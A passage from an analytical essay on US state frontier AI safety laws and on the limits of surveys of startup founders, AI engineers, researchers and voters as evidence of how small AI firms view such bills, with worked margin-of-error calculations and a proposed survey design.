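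Schwartz's example was good, but it concerned privacy. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and many of them apply once a company handles data about 100,000 residents. A popular app with two employees can reach that number. The frontier laws depend on the scale of training instead, and Davis Wright Tremaine found that all three states use nearly the same thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes Hochul, who called RAISE's match with California's law a "unified benchmark" when she signed the bill.

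The remaining differences, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, affect only the few companies above the computing threshold. A small frontier developer could meet the shortest deadline everywhere, which would be a nuisance but hardly the fatal burden that speakers at the roundtable feared.

Other founders at the event had different worries. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted startups to get access to new frontier models before the public, because large companies would otherwise use them first. None of the three state laws gives large companies early access, but strict testing before release could lead developers to try new models with a few favoured customers. Dmitri Mirakyan of Creed thought companies were using regulation to keep competitors out, and said the most valuable AI law would help people change careers. None of the founders Axios quoted objected to rules on catastrophic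 risk as such.

Startups have a stronger case against the patchwork of state laws when states regulate products. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination had no computing threshold, so it could have applied to ordinary AI companies. According to Akerman, Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, after political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI, and passed a narrower one instead. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. This rule matters far more to Slingshot AI, the network's mental health partner, than SB 315 does. If Congress overrode only the state laws on frontier models, Slingshot would still have to deal with the Illinois therapy rule, and Phaselaw with the privacy laws.

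## What surveys show about founders and smaller AI firms

A limited search found no representative survey of founders or AI startups on SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, though one may exist, perhaps as a private poll by an investor or a trade group. The founders who signed letters about SB 1047 or spoke at the Axios roundtable in June 2026 had volunteered or accepted an invitation. A survey that picked companies at random and got most of them to answer could also reach founders who stayed silent.

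Researchers have surveyed technology founders about regulation, AI startups about their ethics policies, and AI engineers about the chance of a disaster. The results give some indication of founders' general attitudes, but don't show whether they would support a frontier AI safety bill.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A pollster interested in frontier bills could ask a founder any of these:

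- Could advanced AI cause a catastrophe?
- Should government act to prevent one?
- Is this particular bill a good way to do it?
- Would complying with it cost your company anything?

Positions on SB 1047 often didn't follow from views on AI regulation in general or from whether the bill would have covered the company. Mozilla supported AI regulation in general but opposed SB 1047. Daniel Jeffries of Kentauros AI also opposed the bill, though he wanted laws on autonomous weapons and voice-cloning scams. Elon Musk endorsed it even though xAI would have had to comply. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research opposed it, though his company was far below its thresholds.

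Even exact answers to two of the questions can't answer a third. If one poll found that 60% of founders think AI could cause a catastrophe, and another found that 60% want government to regulate AI, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It would be 20% if no founder rejected both views. Some of those who want regulation would also have concerns other than catastrophe in mind, as Simon Bain of OmniIndex did when he asked for action on copyright.

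The word "catastrophe" is also a problem, because the bills' threshold is far below human extinction. A founder could think extinction is absurd and still expect a cyberattack large enough to meet the threshold in SB 1047 or SB 53.

### What technology founders thought of regulation

The best sample of founders comes from a 2017 survey reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). The sample was drawn at random from people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. The typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital.

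Three quarters of the respondents had supported Hillary Clinton for president, and most wanted higher taxes on the rich, but their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. Respondents chose among four statements that each combined a view on regulation with a view on taxes and social programmes. About 79% chose one of the two saying that government should not tightly regulate business.

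This is the strongest survey evidence that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz expressed a view common among founders when they opposed SB 1047. It also suggests why founders the bill would not have harmed might have disliked it. The researchers asked some founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. 93% said yes for Uber and 96% for the florists. Most of the public thought the florists were being unfair.

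Broockman and colleagues concluded that founders' views on regulation came partly from a general faith in markets and entrepreneurs, not only from their industry's interests. They found a similar dislike of regulation among Stanford computer science students, most of whom presumably had no company to protect. A founder could therefore have signed Y Combinator's letter because of such views, without misreading the thresholds or feeling pressure from an investor.

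It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier AI. The survey took place more than five years before ChatGPT, and its sample came from a list that was already four years old. Its questions on regulation covered topics such as Uber, gig workers, drones and how hard it is to fire people. "Tightly regulate business" is also a very different proposal from requiring a few large developers to publish their safety plans.

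In the same survey, founders rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that government regulation of business "does more harm than good". Average agreement was half a point lower when the statement named the financial industry instead of business in general, 0.37 points lower for the pharmaceutical industry, and 0.28 points higher for the technology industry. So founders might react differently to a frontier bill depending on whether it is presented as a rule for technology companies or for makers of a hazardous product.

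The *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017) is more relevant to the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53, but it is a weaker source. The Foundation for American Innovation, then called the Lincoln Network, sponsored it with the advocacy group CALinnovates. The write-up calls its Crunchbase sample representative but doesn't say how many founders answered.

The survey found that 72% wanted Congress to override a federal restriction that stopped 23andMe, a genetic testing company, from showing customers their risk of certain diseases. Support for giving people such data rose to 86% if companies had to explain how uncertain it was. On gig work, 65% thought independent contracting was good for workers, and 80% approved of it if companies had to help workers understand their likely pay and risks.

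These founders were evidently comfortable with a duty to disclose, which is most of what SB 53 imposes, so founders like them may prefer it to SB 1047. But a founder who trusts informed consumers might still want stricter rules when the danger is to other people. Someone who buys a genetic test after reading the warnings has accepted a risk to themselves, whereas people near a power station haven't accepted any risk just because a developer published a report about its model.

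Two other results mainly show how polls can mislead. The survey reported that 73% of founders wanted government to "err on the side of innovation" on self-driving cars, but it described the alternative as being "overly cautious", which few people would choose. It also found 76% in favour of a plan to let government agencies profit from auctioning their radio spectrum. Of those 76 points, 40 came from founders who said they knew nothing about the plan but found it appealing. A poll on SB 1047, which Senator Wiener amended five times in one summer, would probably also have collected many opinions from people who knew nothing about the bill.

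### AI startups and their ethics policies

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI development*, surveyed AI startups, which are much more like the companies in the dispute over frontier bills. They wrote to founders, chief technical officers and other executives between January and March 2021. The companies that replied had 36 employees on average, and almost half had fewer than 11. About 80% of the replies came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

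Of these startups, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) later reported 59% from a larger set of replies. It also found that 45% had considered diversity when selecting data and 36% had sought expert advice.

Many small AI companies had set rules for themselves before any law required them to, but most of those rules concerned privacy and bias rather than weapons or loss of control. A company's policy also doesn't show what its founder thinks of legislation. A founder whose company has such a policy might want a law that holds careless competitors to similar standards, or might think voluntary policies make a law unnecessary.

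Bessen and colleagues found that many startups with principles had never made a business sacrifice to follow them, such as dropping training data, firing someone or turning down a sale. Startups were more likely to have made such sacrifices if they shared data with large technology companies and had experience with the European Union's data protection law. Regulation might have made them more careful, but it is equally possible that companies with sensitive data were more careful to begin with and also more likely to be regulated.

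Impink found that taking costly ethical actions was associated with more investment, but having an ethics policy was not. Investors may have been sensible to give the policies little weight. A founder's signature on a letter about someone else's duties deserves similarly little weight, whichever side the letter took.

### Did AI engineers expect a catastrophe?

The most quoted figure on risk comes from the first State of AI Engineering survey, which the venture capital firm Amplify Partners ran in September 2023. Respondents' average "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI leads to disaster, was about 40%, according to Techopedia's *AI Engineers Think There is a 40% Chance AI Kills Humanity*.

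Amplify was more careful than that headline, saying that the engineers had no consensus and that the survey had defined neither p(doom) nor a time period. One respondent could have been estimating the chance of extinction this century and another the chance of severe social disruption at any time. An average of such answers has no clear meaning, and it isn't an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

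The same survey answers can look moderate or alarming depending on the cut-off used to report them. In Amplify's summary, 12% of respondents saw no chance of doom, fewer than 1% were certain of it and a majority put the chance below 50%. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* reports that over 60% put it above 25%. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, so it had a reason to choose that cut-off. Both statements can be true if more than a tenth of respondents answered between 25% and 50%.

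PauseAI also describes the respondents as "AI engineers / startup founders". Some of the 841 ran small startups, but others worked at Fortune 500 companies. About three quarters had one of the five most common job titles, all of which were for engineers or data scientists. The average therefore mainly reflects the views of technical staff, whose employers may have disagreed with them, as OpenAI and Google did with some of their employees over SB 1047.

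Even taken at face value, the figure doesn't show what the engineers wanted government to do. Someone who thinks disaster is likely might support SB 1047, dismiss it as far too weak, or prefer that researchers focus on technical fixes.

Amplify has repeated the survey since. The highlights of *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) cover which models and tools engineers use, plus one question on whether everyone will have an AI girlfriend by 2030. The next edition had 1,048 respondents, according to *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), and Notion was one of two companies that helped run it. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026) describes the respondents as "a fairly AI-native group of people", so they may not be typical even of software engineers.

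### What 95 answers can show

Recent polls of founders deal mostly with jobs and business confidence. Mercury, which provides banking services to startups, surveyed 1,500 early-stage founders and executives in the United States in May 2025, according to Center for American Entrepreneurship's *Worried AI will replace you?* (2025). Its published results cover confidence and hiring. In March 2026 the news site Technical.ly reported that over half of 95 early-stage companies surveyed thought AI would create more jobs, according to the summary in Job Ripper AI's *Survey* (2026).

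Chance alone limits what 95 answers can show. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A survey's margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of respondents who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. About 95% of random samples come within that margin of the true figure. With 95 respondents who split evenly, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 95), or about 10 percentage points. If 55% of them expect AI to create jobs, the true figure could easily be 46% or 64%, so those who expect this might not be a majority.

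In the Technical.ly survey, 80% of AI-focused startups expected jobs in their sector to grow, compared with 30% of the others. If about half of the 95 companies were in each group, the margins of error would be 11 and 13 points, so a 50-point gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance, even in a sample this small.

But the formula works only if the people who answered were a random sample. The table gives the margin of error each survey would have had on an evenly split question if they were. For the survey by Broockman and colleagues, the margin is based on the 603 respondents who were US citizens or residents, because the researchers left out the other 88.

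| Survey | Respondents | How they were chosen | Margin if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and colleagues, 2017 | 691 founders and chief executives | Random sample of 4,245, of whom 16% replied | 4 points |
| Bessen and colleagues, 2021 | 225 AI startups | 3,790 contacted, of whom 6% replied | 7 points |
| Impink, reported 2024 | 376 AI startups | 4,593 contacted, of whom 8% replied | 5 points |
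| Amplify Partners, 2023 | 841 people in AI engineering | Open link | 3 points |
| Mercury, 2025 | 1,500 founders and executives | Not stated | 3 points |
| Technical.ly, 2026 | 95 early-stage companies | Not stated | 10 points |

Mercury's poll and the engineering survey may not be the most accurate, even though they look that way in the last column, because neither is known to have used a random sample. People who follow a link to an AI survey may differ from those who ignore it in ways that affect their answers.

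Low response rates create the same problem for surveys that began with a good list. If startups with ethical principles were twice as likely to answer a survey about ethics as startups without them, the 59% that Impink found would correspond to only 42% of the companies he contacted. That 17-point error is more than three times the margin of error for his sample, and no one could detect it from the answers. If ten times as many companies had replied with the same imbalance, the result would still have been 59%, but the smaller margin of error would have made it look more convincing.

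Bessen and colleagues addressed this risk with Heckman selection, a method that uses a company's observable traits to estimate how likely it was to reply, then adjusts the analysis to match. As they acknowledged, the method can't fully correct for differences missing from their data, and a founder's interest in ethics is an obvious example.

The 2017 founder survey has a more reliable sample than the AI startup surveys. Its response rate was at least twice as high, and respondents closely resembled the people the researchers had tried to reach, except that founders of closed companies were less likely to reply. Reweighting the answers to correct for known differences did not change the main results. The survey's age and subject therefore limit its value as evidence on frontier bills more than its sample does.

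### Why other groups can't stand in for AI startups

Polls of voters are more common. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of approaches. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and only 16% wanted to override state AI laws.

Legislators have good reason to care about those numbers, but a sample of 1,007 voters would probably include no AI company founders. Voters also have less at stake in the details than founders do. Some founders who built on open-weight models might have told a pollster that they wanted an off switch and still opposed SB 1047, including its shutdown requirement.

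In May 2026, Tech Oversight (2026) published polls about a specific federal AI bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted. The polls covered 866 likely voters in Obernolte's California congressional district and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district. Tech Oversight was campaigning against the bill, so the wording of its questions needs checking before anyone relies on the answers. Even if the questions were well worded, the polls measured the opinions of likely voters in two districts, not those of startups.

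Reports of polls also need checking. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 launch press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, gave the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in its first paragraph and 86% further down.

AI researchers know more about the technology than most voters, but a survey of them is not a survey of startup founders. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent to almost 100,000 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the respondents. Industry and the public sector together accounted for the other 23%, so people at small companies made up only part of that 23%.

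When asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% of the researchers named an existential risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the engineers' average of 40%, because a person can think that disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also leaves out much of what frontier bills cover. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of the 11% who named malicious use may have been thinking of attacks on infrastructure.

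O'Donovan and colleagues criticised an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers for asking them to estimate the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. They argued that treating respondents as forecasters hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The criticism is fair, but a question that allows only one worry doesn't measure how seriously people take their second and third. According to PauseAI, the average probability in the earlier survey ranged from 14% to 19.4% depending on the question's wording.

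In the earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, but disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Either side of that disagreement could have included both supporters and opponents of SB 1047.

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed more people who build products. Its 414 participants, from 43 countries, included managers, developers and security specialists, and their knowledge of ethical principles and government initiatives varied widely. But the survey was not limited to startups, and knowing about a government initiative doesn't necessarily mean approving of it.

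Surveys of small businesses can seem like the best substitute for surveys of founders, because many startups are small businesses. CIO Dive reported on a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 65% of small business owners worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024. Their concern is probably real, given how far state privacy laws reach.

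But the question combined three kinds of law, so an owner worried only about privacy rules would count towards the 65%. The respondents were also small firms in general. Using AI to answer the phone doesn't make a restaurant a frontier developer, and the restaurant has little in common with a company that fine-tunes models. Surveys of European startups about the EU's AI Act would need similar care, because that act regulates uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and founders could be answering about duties that no American frontier law would give them.

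Estimates of compliance costs also need careful reading. Palagashvili's *Exploring How Regulations Shape Technology Startups* found that about 40% of startup executives said regulations directly influenced their business model. This suggests that founders' complaints about regulation have some basis, but the finding concerns regulation in general, not AI safety bills in particular.

The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites an analysis by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which fixed compliance costs rise by 200% and a startup's operating margin falls from 13% to minus 7%. If revenue and other costs stay the same, compliance must have risen from 10% of the startup's revenue to 30%. That could ruin a company that already had heavy compliance duties. The article's example is a three-person team making software to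 screen job applicants, which other state laws might well cover. A startup far below 10^26 FLOP has no frontier duties, so an increase in the cost of meeting them would not affect it.

### What a survey on a frontier bill would need

A founder's estimate of what a bill would cost may be wrong, especially if the founder has misread the bill's thresholds. A useful survey would therefore ask for facts as well as opinions, including the size of the company's largest training run, its plans for larger ones and whose models it builds on. Researchers could then work out whether the bill would cover the company or affect its suppliers.

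A survey of founders could also borrow the method of the 2017 wording experiments. Half of the founders, chosen at random, would read a short description of the bill, and the other half would read the same description with the bill's thresholds added. If opposition were much lower in the second group, that would suggest many founders had objected because they expected the bill to cover them. If opposition were about the same in both groups, their objections would more likely concern open models, investment or regulation in general. The survey would have to give the date of the version it described and let founders say that they had never heard of the bill.

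Finding enough respondents would be harder. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, researchers would need answers from about 350 of the 4,200 AI startups that the National Venture Capital Association counted in California. At Impink's 8% response rate, they would have to contact about 4,400 startups, more than the association counted. At the 2017 survey's 16% rate, they would have to contact about 2,200.

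A perfect random sample would also include too few of the companies most likely to be covered to show what they think. If 20 of the 4,200 startups hoped to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, a sample of 350 would probably include one or two of them. Researchers would have to survey all 20 separately and keep their answers apart from the main results. Otherwise a poll could show that most startups accepted a frontier bill even if nearly all the companies that might have to comply with it opposed it.
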